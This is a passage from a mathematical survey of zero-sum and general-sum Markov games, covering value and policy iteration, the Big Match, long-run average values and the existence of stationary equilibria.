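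Value iteration reached an accuracy of one millionth in round 49. The first round changes the guess by about 2 at most, so a discount factor of 0.92 alone would guarantee this accuracy only after a little over 200 rounds. As in the worked example, play tends to end early. The client ends the contract with two or fewer tasks left or with seven or more, and the provider ends it with six or more, so the contract continues only with three, four or five tasks left.

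A player who compares the termination payment exactly with an approximate value could miss a state in which they should stop. Feng and Guo therefore let each player stop wherever the payment is within ε/4 of the approximate value. They prove that if the values are accurate enough, each player's policy guarantees a result within ε of the best that player can guarantee.

### Why value iteration may never finish

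The worked example's data are all rational, but its value contains √41 and is therefore irrational. The guesses 2/3, 7/10, 47/67 and 315/449 are rational, and so is every later one, so value iteration never reaches the value exactly, though it gets as close as we like.

A Markov game can have an irrational value even when its data are rational. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division never produce an irrational number from rational data, so Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, concludes that we can't expect a finite algorithm that uses only these operations. In contrast, a matrix game with rational entries always has a rational value, which a linear program can find exactly.

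Raghavan lists classes of Markov games in which rational data do lead to rational values. Turn-based games are one of them, because the values under a pair of pure stationary policies solve linear equations with rational coefficients. Another class is single-controller games, in which only one player's actions affect the transitions. If that player is Column, then Row's mixed action x in state s guarantees v(s) when

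Σ x(a) · r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) · v(s′) ≥ v(s)

for every action b of Column. The unknowns x and v never multiply each other, so one linear program finds the values of all states and an optimal policy for Row. In the worked example, both players' actions decide whether play continues, so the constraints multiply v by the probability of top and are not linear.

### Policy iteration

Raghavan points out that value iteration makes no use of the optimal mixed actions it finds along the way. Policy iteration does, by working out what they would earn if a player kept to them forever. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp proposed such a method in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966). In its discounted form, each round has three steps:

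1. Solve the stage games under the current guess, and take Column's optimal mixed action in each state.
2. Suppose that Column uses these mixed actions forever, and solve the Markov decision process that Row then faces.
3. Take the values of that process as the new guess.

From the first round on, the guess w is an upper bound on v, because it is the most Row can earn against a fixed policy of Column's. If Column plays optimally in the stage games under w for one step, and the play after that is worth w, Row can get at most Tw, which is no more than w. Row can therefore get at most Tw in total if Column keeps playing that way. So each round lowers the upper bound at least as far as a round of value iteration would, and the method always converges.

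In the worked example, the guesses are 0.8, 0.7059, 0.7018 and 0.7016. They converge no faster than value iteration does. From the second round on, Row's best reply is to play bottom, which ends the game, so looking further ahead makes no difference.

The drawback is step 2, which requires solving a whole Markov decision process in every round. Bertsekas (2021), in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, describes a compromise by van der Wal that replaces this step with a limited number of one-player value iterations. With one such iteration per round, the method is ordinary value iteration, and as the number increases it approaches Hoffman and Karp's method.

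### A faster method that can cycle

Moshe Pollatschek and Benjamin Avi-Itzhak proposed a version in 1969 that needs less computation. It also solves the stage games in every round, but then fixes both players' mixed actions. No decisions remain, so the new guess is the solution of a linear system, v = (I − γP)⁻¹r.

In the first round of the worked example, both players choose their first action with probability ⅓. If they always play this way, the game is worth 12/17 ≈ 0.7059. The second round gives 0.7015622, which is already within 0.0000002 of the value.

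The case of one live state shows why this method is fast. The value is then the point where the graph of T crosses the diagonal, so that Tf = f. Fixing both players' mixed actions replaces the graph with its tangent at the current guess, and solving the linear system finds where the tangent crosses the diagonal. This is Newton's method, which converges very quickly once the guess is close to the solution of a smooth equation.

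Further away, it can fail. Van der Wal (1978), in *Discounted Markov games*, showed that the method does not converge in general. Consider this game, with one live state and γ = ¾:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 1, play continues | 2, play ends |
| **Row: bottom** | 0, play continues | 0, play continues |

The value is 2, because Row plays top and Column plays right to pay 2 once instead of 1 repeatedly. If the method starts from a guess of 0, the stage game has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), so Row plays top and Column plays left. If they do this forever, Row receives 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − ¾) = 4, so the new guess is 4. The rows are then (4, 2) and (3, 3). Row now plays bottom, because waiting for a future worth 4 seems better than ending the game for 2. But if Row plays bottom forever, Row receives nothing, and the new guess is 0. The method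 therefore alternates between 0 and 4 and never reaches 2.

Value iteration from 0 gives 1, 1.75 and 2, reaching the exact value in three rounds. Hoffman and Karp's method and the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method both reach a guess of 4. In the second round, Hoffman and Karp's method fixes only Column's policy and lets Row choose a best reply. If Column plays right, Row plays top and receives 2, so the next guess is 2. The Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method also holds Row to bottom, so its guess drops to 0.

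The graph of T in this game rises with slope ¾, stays flat at 2 for guesses between 4/3 and 8/3, and then rises with slope ¾ again. Because it bends downwards at one corner and upwards at the other, following a tangent on one side can move the guess far past the solution, and following the next tangent can move it back. Bertsekas notes that this can't happen in a finite Markov decision process. With only one player, who maximises, T is a maximum of linear functions, so its graph only bends upwards. Each new guess is then the payoff of an actual policy and at least as high as the last, and the method ends after finitely many rounds.

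Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak did prove convergence under a condition, which Raghavan states. For each current state, take every possible next state and find the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities with which the players' actions can lead there. These differences must add up to at most (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 0.11, so the condition holds only if the players have very little influence on the transitions. The cycling game fails the condition because its limit is ⅓ and the probability of staying in the live state ranges from 0 to 1. Winnicki and Srikant (2023) write in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Zero-Sum Markov* that whether the method converges for a broad class of models has been an open question for over fifty years.

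### Attempts to repair it

Despite this flaw, the method did well in experiments by Michèle Breton that Raghavan reports. On random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state, it was the fastest method whenever it converged. Hoffman and Karp's method was better than Shapley's at finding the values but worse at finding nearly optimal policies.

In 1991, Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski proposed shortening each Newton step until the squared distance between f and Tf falls by enough. They claimed that this method always converges. Badger and colleagues found a counterexample with three states, in which only the minimiser has a choice, and only in one state. The starting guess lies at a corner of T. From there, the squared distance grows along the Newton direction however short the step, so the search for a suitable step length never ends.

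Badger and colleagues propose a different repair, residual conditioned policy iteration. It computes the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak guess and checks the largest gap between that guess and its image under T. If the gap is at most γ times the previous one, or if a limited number of value iteration rounds can bring it that low, the method accepts the result. Otherwise it discards the guess and does one ordinary round of value iteration. Either way, the new gap is at most γ times the old one, so the method cannot cycle. In the cycling game, without the optional extra rounds, the method rejects the guess of 4 twice, moves to 1 and then 1.75 by value iteration, and accepts the exact value of 2 in the third round.

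Badger and colleagues timed the methods on random Markov games. The small games had 20 to 100 states and discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99, and the large ones had 200 to 1,000 states and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999.

| Method | Work after solving the stage games | Always converges | Median time, small games | Median time, large games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | None | Yes | 3.4 s | 253.0 s |
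| Hoffman–Karp | One Markov decision process | Yes | 0.5 s | Not timed |
| Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | One linear system | No | 0.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Residual conditioned policy iteration | One linear system and a check | Yes | 0.3 s | 2.3 s |

The check adds almost no computing time here, and it matters on harder problems. Badger and colleagues also tested inventory problems in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within given limits. On some of the large ones, the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method got stuck in a cycle. Residual conditioned policy iteration had a median time of about 85 seconds on that set, compared with more than six and a half hours for value iteration.

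## What changes when players care about the long-run average?

As γ approaches 1, value iteration needs more and more rounds, and at γ = 1 the proof of Shapley's theorem no longer works. With average payoffs, a player may have no optimal policy, and even a nearly optimal one may have to depend on the past.

Write λ for the discount rate 1 − γ, and multiply every discounted total by λ, so that a steady payoff of 1 is worth 1 however patient the players are. On this scale the value solves

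v(s) = val[ λ r(s, ·, ·) + (1 − λ) Σ P(s′ | s, ·, ·) · v(s′) ].

At λ = 0, applying the right-hand side to two guesses is no longer guaranteed to bring them closer together. The payoffs also drop out of the equation, and every constant function solves it.

The other half of the proof also fails, because the weight on the value of the final state stays at 1. Row can therefore keep the value high at every step without ever receiving the corresponding payoffs.

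### The Big Match

In 1957 Dean Gillette published a game in which exactly this happens. Game theorists call it the Big Match. It has one live state:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 1 now and forever | 0 now and forever |
| **Row: bottom** | 0, play continues | 1, play continues |

*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) describes the Big Match as a guessing game. Row plays top to predict that Column will play left and bottom to predict right, and earns 1 for a correct prediction. The first time Row predicts left, the payoff of that step repeats forever.

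With discounting the game is easy. If the live state is worth ½, the stage game is

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row: bottom** | (1 − λ)/2 | (1 + λ)/2 |

Column can limit Row's expected payoff to ½ by flipping a fair coin. Row can guarantee ½ by playing top with probability λ/(1 + λ), which gives the same expected payoff against either column. So the value is ½ at every discount rate. At λ = 0.01, Row plays top once in 101 steps on average.

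That policy works only for the discount rate it was designed for. Suppose Row uses it when λ is really 0.001, and Column always plays right. Row then earns 1 per step for about 100 steps, plays top, and earns nothing afterwards, which is worth only 1/11.

With average payoffs, no stationary policy guarantees Row more than 0. If Row plays top with positive probability, Column can always play right, and the game eventually ends with payoff 0 forever. If Row never plays top, Column can always play left, and Row gets 0. This problem isn't visible in the equation at λ = 0, because the bottom row of the stage game becomes (v, v). The stage game then has value v for every v between 0 and 1, and bottom is always an optimal action.

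Letting the policy depend on time doesn't help Row. For any policy that ignores Column's moves, there is a step N after which Row has less than a 1% chance of playing top for the first time. Column can play right through step N and left afterwards. If Row plays top by step N, the game ends with 0 forever. If Row never plays top, every payoff after step N is 0. Row's expected long-run average is therefore below 0.01.

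### A policy that remembers

In 1968 Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed that Row can get as close to ½ as desired by watching Column. In the version that Renault proves, Row keeps a counter k that starts at a whole number M, rises by 1 each time Column plays right, and falls by 1 each time Column plays left. At every step Row plays top with probability 1/(k + 1)².

While Column plays right, Row collects 1s and becomes less likely to end the game. While Column plays left, Row earns nothing but becomes more likely to play top, which would win 1 forever if Column played left again. If the counter reaches 0, Row plays top for certain. Whatever Column does, Row's expected average over the first n steps is at least

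M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n).

For M = 9 this is 0.45 − 4.5/n. For M = 99 it is 0.495 − 49.5/n, which is better in the long run but guarantees nothing over the first hundred steps.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that Row's average is close to ½ or higher over any long stretch in which the game stays live. The counter never falls below 0 while the game is live, so Column has played left at most M more times than right.

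Second, Column cannot make the game end badly too often. Count a live game as worth ½, a game that ended on left as worth 1, and one that ended on right as worth 0. Let w(k) = k/(2(k + 1)). The claim is that from a counter of k, the expected worth after any number of steps is at least w(k). After zero steps it is ½, which is more than w(k). For the induction, Row plays top with probability 1/(k + 1)² and the game stays live with probability k(k + 2)/(k + 1)². The expected worth is then at least

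[1 + k(k + 2) · w(k − 1)]/(k + 1)² if Column plays left, and

k(k + 2) · w(k + 1)/(k + 1)² if Column plays right.

Both expressions equal w(k), so neither choice lets Column push the expected worth below w(M).

Row needs all this only because Column can change its policy over time. In *Playing against a stationary opponent*, Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) consider a Column who must commit to a stationary policy. Row can then flip a coin at the first step, play top on heads, and play bottom forever on tails. If Column plays left with probability y, Row earns an average of y per step after heads and 1 − y after tails, so Row averages ½ overall at every discount rate. They also construct a game with a single live state in which Row must still react to Column's actions, even though Column's policy never changes.

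### Limits of discounted values

The value of the Big Match is ½ at every discount rate λ, but in most games the value varies with λ. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that it always converges as λ goes to 0. Renault outlines the argument. The condition that two stationary policies are optimal can be written as finitely many polynomial inequalities in λ, the values and the action probabilities. A theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg eliminates the action probabilities, leaving polynomial conditions on λ and the values alone, so near λ = 0 each state's value is a power series in λ^(1/m) for some whole number m. The value of the n-step game, divided by n, converges to the same limit as n grows.

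Renault has an example in which a square root appears:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 0, play continues | 1 now and forever |
| **Row: bottom** | 1 now and forever | 0 now and forever |

The discounted value and Row's optimal probability of playing top are both 1/(1 + √λ), which is 0.91 at λ = 0.01 and 0.99 at λ = 0.0001. The value tends to 1 as λ tends to 0. With average payoffs, Row can guarantee any p below 1 by always playing top with probability p.

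No policy guarantees exactly 1, though. If Row never risks playing bottom, Column plays left forever and Row gets 0. If Row risks it at some step, Column can play right at that step and win with positive probability. As λ goes to 0, Row's discounted-optimal policies converge to always playing top, which lets Column hold Row to 0. Sorin warns that a limit of optimal policies need not be optimal.

### The uniform value

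Convergence lets a player estimate what a long game of known length is worth, but it doesn't guarantee that one policy can do well when the length is unknown. A number v is the uniform value if, for every ε > 0, each player has a single policy that guarantees v to within ε in every sufficiently long game. The same policies also work at every sufficiently small discount rate.

Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that every finite zero-sum Markov game has a uniform value v, which equals Bewley and Kohlberg's limit. Mertens and Neyman's policies also work in the infinite game. Row's policy guarantees v − ε even if we measure each play by the lower limit of its running mean payoff, and Column's holds Row to v + ε even if we use the upper limit. The value is therefore the same under either definition of the average payoff.

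At each step of such a policy, Row plays optimally as if the game had some discount rate λ. Row also keeps a score, which tends to rise when a payoff exceeds the discounted value of the next state and to fall when it is lower. Row then uses a smaller λ when the score is higher. Blackwell and Ferguson's policy has this form, since 1/(k + 1)² equals λ/(1 + λ) when λ = 1/(k(k + 2)). When the counter k is 9, Row plays as if λ were 1/99.

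To see why this works, suppose for a moment that λ is fixed. Optimal play ensures that, on average,

λ · payoff + (1 − λ) · v(next state) ≥ v(current state),

which rearranges to

v(next state) − v(current state) ≥ λ · (v(next state) − payoff).

If payoffs fall short of the value, the value of the state tends to rise to compensate. Values are bounded, so this can't continue forever. When λ varies, Bewley and Kohlberg's series implies that the resulting changes in v are small enough for the argument to still hold.

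Row has to see the past payoffs to use such a policy. Sorin notes that this information is necessary and sufficient for the general result, whereas in a discounted game the current state is enough.

These policies need little memory. Over n steps, Blackwell and Ferguson's counter can take a number of values proportional to n. Hansen and colleagues show that, with high probability, on the order of log n memory states are enough in any finite zero-sum game. Their counter changes by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. It moves only occasionally, with probabilities that make its expected change the same as in Mertens and Neyman's policy. This works even if Column can see the counter.

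In the Big Match, a fixed number of memory states, however large, is useless to Row if Column can see Row's memory, but a fixed number is enough if Row can hide the memory and also knows the step number. Whether the same is true of every game is an open problem.

### A formula for the value

The existence theorems did not characterise the value explicitly. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) did so nearly forty years later in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, by reducing the game to a single large matrix game.

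Suppose that in a game with S states and a fixed starting state, Row uses a pure stationary policy i and Column a pure stationary policy j. Let P be the resulting transition matrix. By Cramer's rule, the discounted payoff is a ratio of determinants, D(i, j)/D₀(i, j). Here D₀(i, j) is det(I − (1 − λ)P), and D(i, j) is the determinant of the same matrix with the starting state's column replaced by λ times the vector of stage payoffs.

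Now choose a number z and consider the matrix game in which Row picks i, Column picks j, and Column pays Row

D(i, j) − z · D₀(i, j).

The value of this matrix game falls as z rises, and it is 0 exactly when z is the discounted value. At that z, Row can guarantee at least 0 by taking an optimal stationary policy of the original game and drawing one action from it for each state. The determinants are linear in each state's action probabilities, so the expected entry equals D − zD₀ evaluated at the stationary policy. Since D/D₀ is at least z against every j, the expected entry is never negative. The same argument for Column shows that the value is at most 0.

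For average payoffs, we divide the value of the matrix game by λ^S and take the limit as λ goes to 0. The uniform value is the z at which this limit changes from positive to negative.

The Big Match has three states, counting the two in which play can end. After division by λ³, the matrix for the live state is

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | (1 − z)/λ | −z/λ |
| **Row: bottom** | −z | 1 − z |

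For z between 0 and 1, its value is (1 − 2z)/(1 + λ). As λ tends to 0, this tends to 1 − 2z, which changes sign at z = ½.

In larger games, a computer can find the sign for a trial z by linear programming and then halve the interval that contains the value. But the matrix has one row for each of Row's pure stationary policies, so the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of states.

### When stationary policies are enough

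The Big Match is difficult because a single action can fix all later payoffs. Many games don't have this feature, and in some of them stationary policies are optimal for average payoffs. Suppose we can find a number g and a number h(s) for each state such that

g + h(s) = val[ r(s, ·, ·) + Σ P(s′ | s, ·, ·) · h(s′) ].

Here g is the average payoff per step, and differences in h measure the one-time advantage of starting in one state instead of another. If Row plays optimally in each of these stage games, adding up the inequalities for n steps gives

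E[ r₁ + … + rₙ ] ≥ ng + h(s₁) − E[ h(sₙ₊₁) ].

When we divide by n and let n grow, the terms with h go to zero, so Row guarantees a long-run average of g. By the same argument, Column can hold Row to g.

Such numbers exist if there is a state s₀ that play reaches from every state within K steps on average, whatever the players do. Let V(s) be the discounted value before multiplying by λ, and suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Starting in s instead of s₀ changes the total by at most K through the payoffs on the way to s₀, and by at most another K through the delay. So V(s) − V(s₀) stays between −2K and 2K however small λ is. We can therefore let λ go to 0 along a sequence for which V(s) − V(s₀) converges to some h(s) and λV(s₀) converges to some g. In the limit, Shapley's equation becomes the equation above. The Big Match has no such s₀, because its two ways of ending lead to different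 states that play never leaves.

Hoffman and Karp proved in 1966 that stationary optimal policies exist in irreducible games, where play can get from every state to every other under all stationary policies. Any state can then serve as s₀, but one suitable state is enough, such as an empty queue if the queue always empties again. Federgruen uses a still weaker condition, called unichain, which requires that under each pair of pure stationary policies there is only one group of states that play can enter and never leave. The group may differ from pair to pair.

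Turn-based games have stationary optimal policies for another reason. At every discount rate λ, some pair of pure stationary policies is optimal, and there are only finitely many pairs. Each pair's payoff is a ratio of polynomials in λ, and two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many points. One pair must therefore remain optimal for all λ below some threshold, and that pair is also optimal for average payoffs, though the average value may depend on the starting state. Blackwell used this argument for Markov decision processes in 1962, and Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman proved the result for turn-based games in 1969.

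### Value iteration without discounting

With γ = 1 and a starting guess of 0, value iteration computes the value fₙ(s) of the n-step game. By Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem, fₙ(s)/n converges to the average value in every finite zero-sum game. But the policies from value iteration can still be bad when repeated forever. In the Big Match, fₙ is n/2 in the live state, so fₙ/n equals the average value, 1/2, from the first round. Row's optimal probability of playing top in round n is 1/(n + 1), but playing top with that fixed probability at every step guarantees an average of only 0.

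The difference between fₙ and n times the average value may also grow without limit. In the game with value 1/(1 + √λ), it grows roughly like √n.

Under the unichain condition, value iteration can provide a stopping rule. In each round, the smallest and largest changes in the guesses across all states are lower and upper bounds on g. If Row keeps to the mixed actions from that round, Row guarantees at least the lower bound, and Column's mixed actions hold Row to at most the upper bound. We can stop when the bounds are within ε of each other. Since only differences between states matter, Federgruen subtracts the guess for one reference state from all the others, which stops the numbers from growing.

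Periodic behaviour can prevent the bounds from meeting. Suppose play alternates between states A and B, the players have no choices, and the payoff is 1 in A and 0 in B. The average payoff is ½. Value iteration from 0 gives guesses for A and B of (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. In every round one guess rises by 1 and the other stays the same, so the bounds remain at 0 and 1.

Federgruen removes the periodicity by changing the transitions. With probability τ, a number between 0 and 1, play moves as before, and otherwise it stays in the same state. The payoffs in each state don't change. On average, every visit lasts longer by the same factor, so each stationary policy pair keeps the same average payoff. With τ = ½, the guesses in the example are (1, 0) and then (1.5, 0.5). Both rise by ½ in the second round, so the bounds agree on the exact answer. In general, under the unichain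 condition, the gap between the bounds shrinks geometrically.

Federgruen's other method requires only that stationary optimal policies exist and that the average value is the same from every starting state. It discounts the future in round n by a factor of 1/(1 + rₙ), where rₙ goes slowly to 0, for example rₙ = 1/n. The method is slower, and with rₙ = 1/n its error shrinks at best about as fast as (ln n)/n.

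*Solving irreducible stochastic mean-payoff games and entropy games by relative Krasnoselskii-Mann iteration* (Akian, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) takes a weighted average of the old and new guesses in every round. Apart from a rescaling of the guesses, this is the same as Federgruen's change to the transitions. The paper adds an explicit bound on the number of rounds for unichain games, proportional to log(1/ε). *Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration for Stochastic Mean Payoff Games* (2022) cites an earlier bound of order log(1/ε)/ε for a related class of games.

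The constant in the new bound can be large. If p is the smallest positive probability of moving between two different states, the constant includes a factor of m((1 + p)/p)^m. Here m is 1 if all transition probabilities are positive, and can be as high as the number of states. With p = 0.1, the factor is 11 for m = 1 but 3,993 for m = 3.

### Uncertain patience

People rarely know exactly how much weight to give the future. Governments negotiating climate policy, for instance, disagree about discount rates. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) asks whether a player can choose a policy that remains nearly optimal when that weight is slightly wrong.

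Neyman lets the steps have any weights that add up to 1 and never increase with time, which covers both discounting and the plain average over n steps. The distance between two lists of weights is the largest difference between them at any single step. By this measure, discount rates of 0.01 and 0.001 are only 0.009 apart, even though they correspond to games that last 100 and 1,000 steps on average.

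In every finite zero-sum game, players can play nearly optimally even if they are slightly wrong about the weighting. For each ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any set of weightings less than δ apart, each player has one policy within ε of optimal for all of them, and the value of the game varies by at most ε across the set.

That policy may have to depend on the history of play, although the state and the time are enough for any single known weighting. All discount rates below δ are less than δ apart, but in the Big Match, if Row ignores Column's moves, Column can hold Row's payoff close to 0 once the discount rate is small enough. Row therefore has to respond to Column's past moves. Neyman explains that if play so far has gone well under some of the weightings, the player can use later steps to protect the payoff under the others.

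Even with one player, an exactly optimal policy can change abruptly as the weight on the first step changes. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and 0 at every later step, and the other gives 0 now and 1 at every later step. The best action switches when the weight on the first step passes ½. Near that point both actions are almost equally good, so a player who accepts a small loss can shift gradually from one to the other by randomising.

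Neyman also identifies games in which robust policies can depend on only the state and the time, including Markov decision processes, turn-based games and irreducible games. When several players have different aims, a finite game has robust equilibria exactly when it has approximate equilibria that work for all sufficiently long horizons. Whether every game with three or more players has such approximate equilibria is an open problem.

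## Is there a stationary equilibrium when the players' aims differ?

Fink and Takahashi proved independently in 1964 that every Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a stationary equilibrium. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that Shapley's theorem is the two-player zero-sum case. As before, a player gains nothing from memory when all opponents use stationary policies.

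The general theorem has a weaker conclusion than Shapley's. Unlike in a zero-sum game, different equilibria can give a player different values, and Row's policy from one equilibrium may not form an equilibrium with Column's policy from another.

### Three equilibria in one small game

Suppose Row and Column share a link that is either broken or working, and γ = ½. A working link never breaks and gives each player a reward of 1 per step. A broken link gives no reward, and each player can either wait or repair it at a cost of ½. If at least one player repairs the link, it works from the next step on. If both repair it, each bears the full cost.

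A working link is worth 1/(1 − ½) = 2, or 1 when valued one step earlier. The stage game in the broken state, with Row's total first, is therefore

| | Column: repair | Column: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: repair** | ½, ½ | ½, 1 |
| **Row: wait** | 1, ½ | half of what each expects from a broken link |

If Row always repairs, Column should wait, and if Row never repairs, Column should repair. This gives two stationary equilibria, with payoffs of (½, 1) and (1, ½). In the only other stationary equilibrium, both players randomise. Repairing is worth ½ whatever the other player does, so a player who randomises expects ½ from a broken link. If the opponent repairs with probability q, waiting is worth q + (1 − q)/4, which equals ½ when q = ⅓, so both players repair with probability ⅓.

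Row prefers the equilibrium in which Column repairs, and Column prefers the one in which Row repairs. If each plays their policy from the equilibrium they prefer, both wait forever and get 0. The most either player can guarantee is ½, by always repairing, but if both do this, either would gain by switching to waiting. "Row's optimal policy" could therefore mean the policy with the best guarantee, a best reply to what Row expects Column to do, or Row's part of an equilibrium that both players have somehow settled on.

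### Why an equilibrium exists

Fink's proof shows that some stationary policies are best replies to one another. Given any stationary policies π, one per player, each player i faces a Markov decision process with an optimal value vᵢ(s) in each state s. Let Bᵢ(π) be the set of all stationary policies for player i that, in each state s, use only actions that attain vᵢ(s). Every policy in Bᵢ(π) is a best reply to the others' policies from every starting state. The set B(π) of all combinations of such policies, one per player, has three properties.

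- It is never empty, because some action is always best.
- It is convex. If we average the action probabilities of two policies in it, state by state, the result still uses only listed actions.
- It has a closed graph. If policies πₙ converge to π, and best replies to πₙ converge to ρ, then ρ is a best reply to π. This holds because, with discounting, vᵢ varies continuously with the other players' policies.

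The stationary policies form a closed, bounded and convex set. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some π belongs to B(π). Every player in this π plays a best reply, so π is a stationary equilibrium. The same argument holds if the players have different discount factors.

The theorem gives no method for finding π. Unlike the Shapley operator, B is not a contraction, and repeated best replies may not converge. In the repair game, if both players start by waiting, each player's best reply is to repair. If both repair, each player's best reply is to wait, so the replies alternate forever.

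Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one, because testing changes of action at a single step is enough. If no such change gains more than ε in any state, then no deviation gains more than ε/(1 − γ), the same bound as in the zero-sum case, as Levy (2013) notes in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*.

### Equilibrium from one state or from all

In a stationary equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. A weaker definition requires this only for one fixed starting state, which allows empty threats in states that play never reaches.

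For example, let γ = ½ and suppose that Row moves first. Row can end the game, which gives Row 1 and Column 5, or pass the move to Column. Column then ends the game at the next step by giving both players 4 or both players 0. Suppose Column's policy is to give 0. Row's best reply is to end the game, and Column gets 5 without having to move. From the first state, neither player can gain by deviating alone. But if Column had to move, carrying out this threat would reduce its payoff by 4. In the only stationary equilibrium, Column gives both players 4, so Row passes, and each player's payoff is worth 2 at the start.

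Economists call an equilibrium Markov perfect if it holds from every state. With ordinary discounted payoffs, a stationary equilibrium for a random starting state is automatically Markov perfect if every state has a positive probability of being the start. When the other players' stationary policies are fixed, a player has a policy that is best from every state. A policy that does worse than this from any state also does worse on average over the starting states, so it can't be an equilibrium policy.

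### Payoffs that depend on how often play visits a state

An ordinary discounted payoff is linear in the frequencies of states and actions. Let d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γⁿ⁻¹ · Pr(sₙ = s, aₙ = a), the discounted share of time that play spends in state s with joint action a. Player i's payoff, multiplied by 1 − γ, is Σ d(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a). Some aims are not linear in d. A patrol may want its visits to match a target distribution over locations, and an explorer may want to spread its visits as evenly as possible.

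In 2025 Gemp and colleagues introduced convex Markov games, in which each player's utility is a concave function of that player's own frequencies. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, let the utility also depend on the other players' frequencies. Fink's proof does not carry over because there are no payoffs per step from which to build stage games, and the set of best replies may not be convex. Gemp and colleagues proved that a stationary equilibrium exists with a fixed-point theorem by Debreu that doesn't need convexity. Barakat and colleagues gave a simpler proof that doesn't use sets of best replies.

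The proof uses a function that moves each player's policy a small step in the direction that raises that player's utility fastest, then projects the result back onto the set of policies. This function is continuous and maps the set of joint policies to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, at which no player can improve to first order.

In general, such a fixed point could be a poor local optimum, but concavity prevents that. The tangent to a player's utility at the fixed point is an ordinary payoff, and because the utility is concave, the tangent never understates the gain from a deviation. With ordinary payoffs, a policy that cannot be improved to first order is optimal, provided that play visits every state. So no deviation gains under the tangent, and therefore none gains under the true utility. Applied to ordinary Markov games, this argument is a new proof of Fink's theorem.

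The argument works for a fixed starting distribution that gives every state positive probability. Barakat and colleagues also state that some equilibrium holds from every starting state, but a one-player example contradicts this. Suppose there are two states, A and B, the player can stay or switch at each step, γ = ½, and the utility is −(d(A) − ½)², where d(A) is the discounted share of time in A. Because the first step has weight ½, a player who starts in A maximizes utility only by leaving at once and staying in B, and one who starts in B only by leaving at once and staying in A. No stationary policy does both, so none is optimal from both starting states.

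### Infinitely many states

Fink's theorem extends to countably infinite state sets when payoffs are bounded, which is enough for many models of queues. In *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, He and Sun (2013) credit the extension to earlier work, first for finite action sets and then for compact ones.

The proof fails if the state is a continuous quantity, such as a price or the stock of a resource. Suppose the broken link in the repair game also has a label between 0 and 1 that affects nothing. Divide the labels into narrow bands, and let Row repair in the odd bands and Column in the even ones. The players' actions at each label form an equilibrium. As the bands get narrower, the payoffs averaged over any interval of labels tend to (¾, ¾). But no equilibrium of the repair game has those payoffs, so a limit of equilibria need not correspond to an equilibrium.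 This problem doesn't arise with finitely many states, because the players cannot alternate ever more finely.

A public coin toss before each step would solve the problem in this example. Row repairs on heads and Column on tails, and each expects ¾. In general, public tosses make the set of equilibrium payoffs of each stage game convex, so a fixed-point theorem applies again. Earlier authors used this to prove that stationary correlated equilibria exist. Their proofs assume that all transitions are absolutely continuous with respect to one fixed distribution over states, meaning that any set with probability 0 under that distribution also has probability 0 under every transition.

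He and Sun identify games in which the state itself can replace the coin. In these games, the density of the next state is a sum of finitely many products of two factors. The first factor may depend on the current state and actions, but it distinguishes next states only coarsely. The second may depend on every detail of the next state, but not on the current state or actions. The players can then use the fine detail as a source of public randomness. One application is a market in which firms face random shocks whose distribution depends on discrete facts about the previous period.

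Some restriction of this kind is necessary, as Levy showed with a game whose transitions are deterministic. A state consists of a generation number n and an infinite sequence of signs, each +1 or −1. Only player n acts, choosing left or right. The game then either ends or moves to generation n + 1 with the first sign deleted. The payoffs give player n a reason to match the next player's action if the deleted sign is +1 and to do the opposite if it is −1. A finite number of players is enough, because they can take turns in a cycle long enough that discounting makes a player's next turn too remote to affect the current choice.

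Suppose that nobody randomises. Each action is then the next player's action, reversed if the deleted sign is −1. Since this holds in every generation, changing any one sign in the sequence reverses today's action. But expected payoffs are defined only for measurable policies, and for any such policy, however small a probability of disagreement we allow, some rule that depends only on the first K signs, for some finite K, matches it that closely. Flipping sign K + 1 reverses the policy's action but not the rule's, so the two agree on exactly half of all sequences, which contradicts the close match.

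Letting the players randomise does not produce a stationary equilibrium. Each state can be reached from two states in the previous generation, one for each deleted sign. Levy chose the payoffs so that, whatever mixed action the next player uses, player n strictly prefers one action in at least one of those two states. The game has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε, even if its payoffs, transitions or discount factor change slightly.

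Absolutely continuous transitions rule out this example and guarantee a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, but an exact stationary equilibrium may still not exist. McLennan found an error in Levy's original example of nonexistence. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, replaced it with an eight-player game that has no stationary equilibrium at any positive discount factor.

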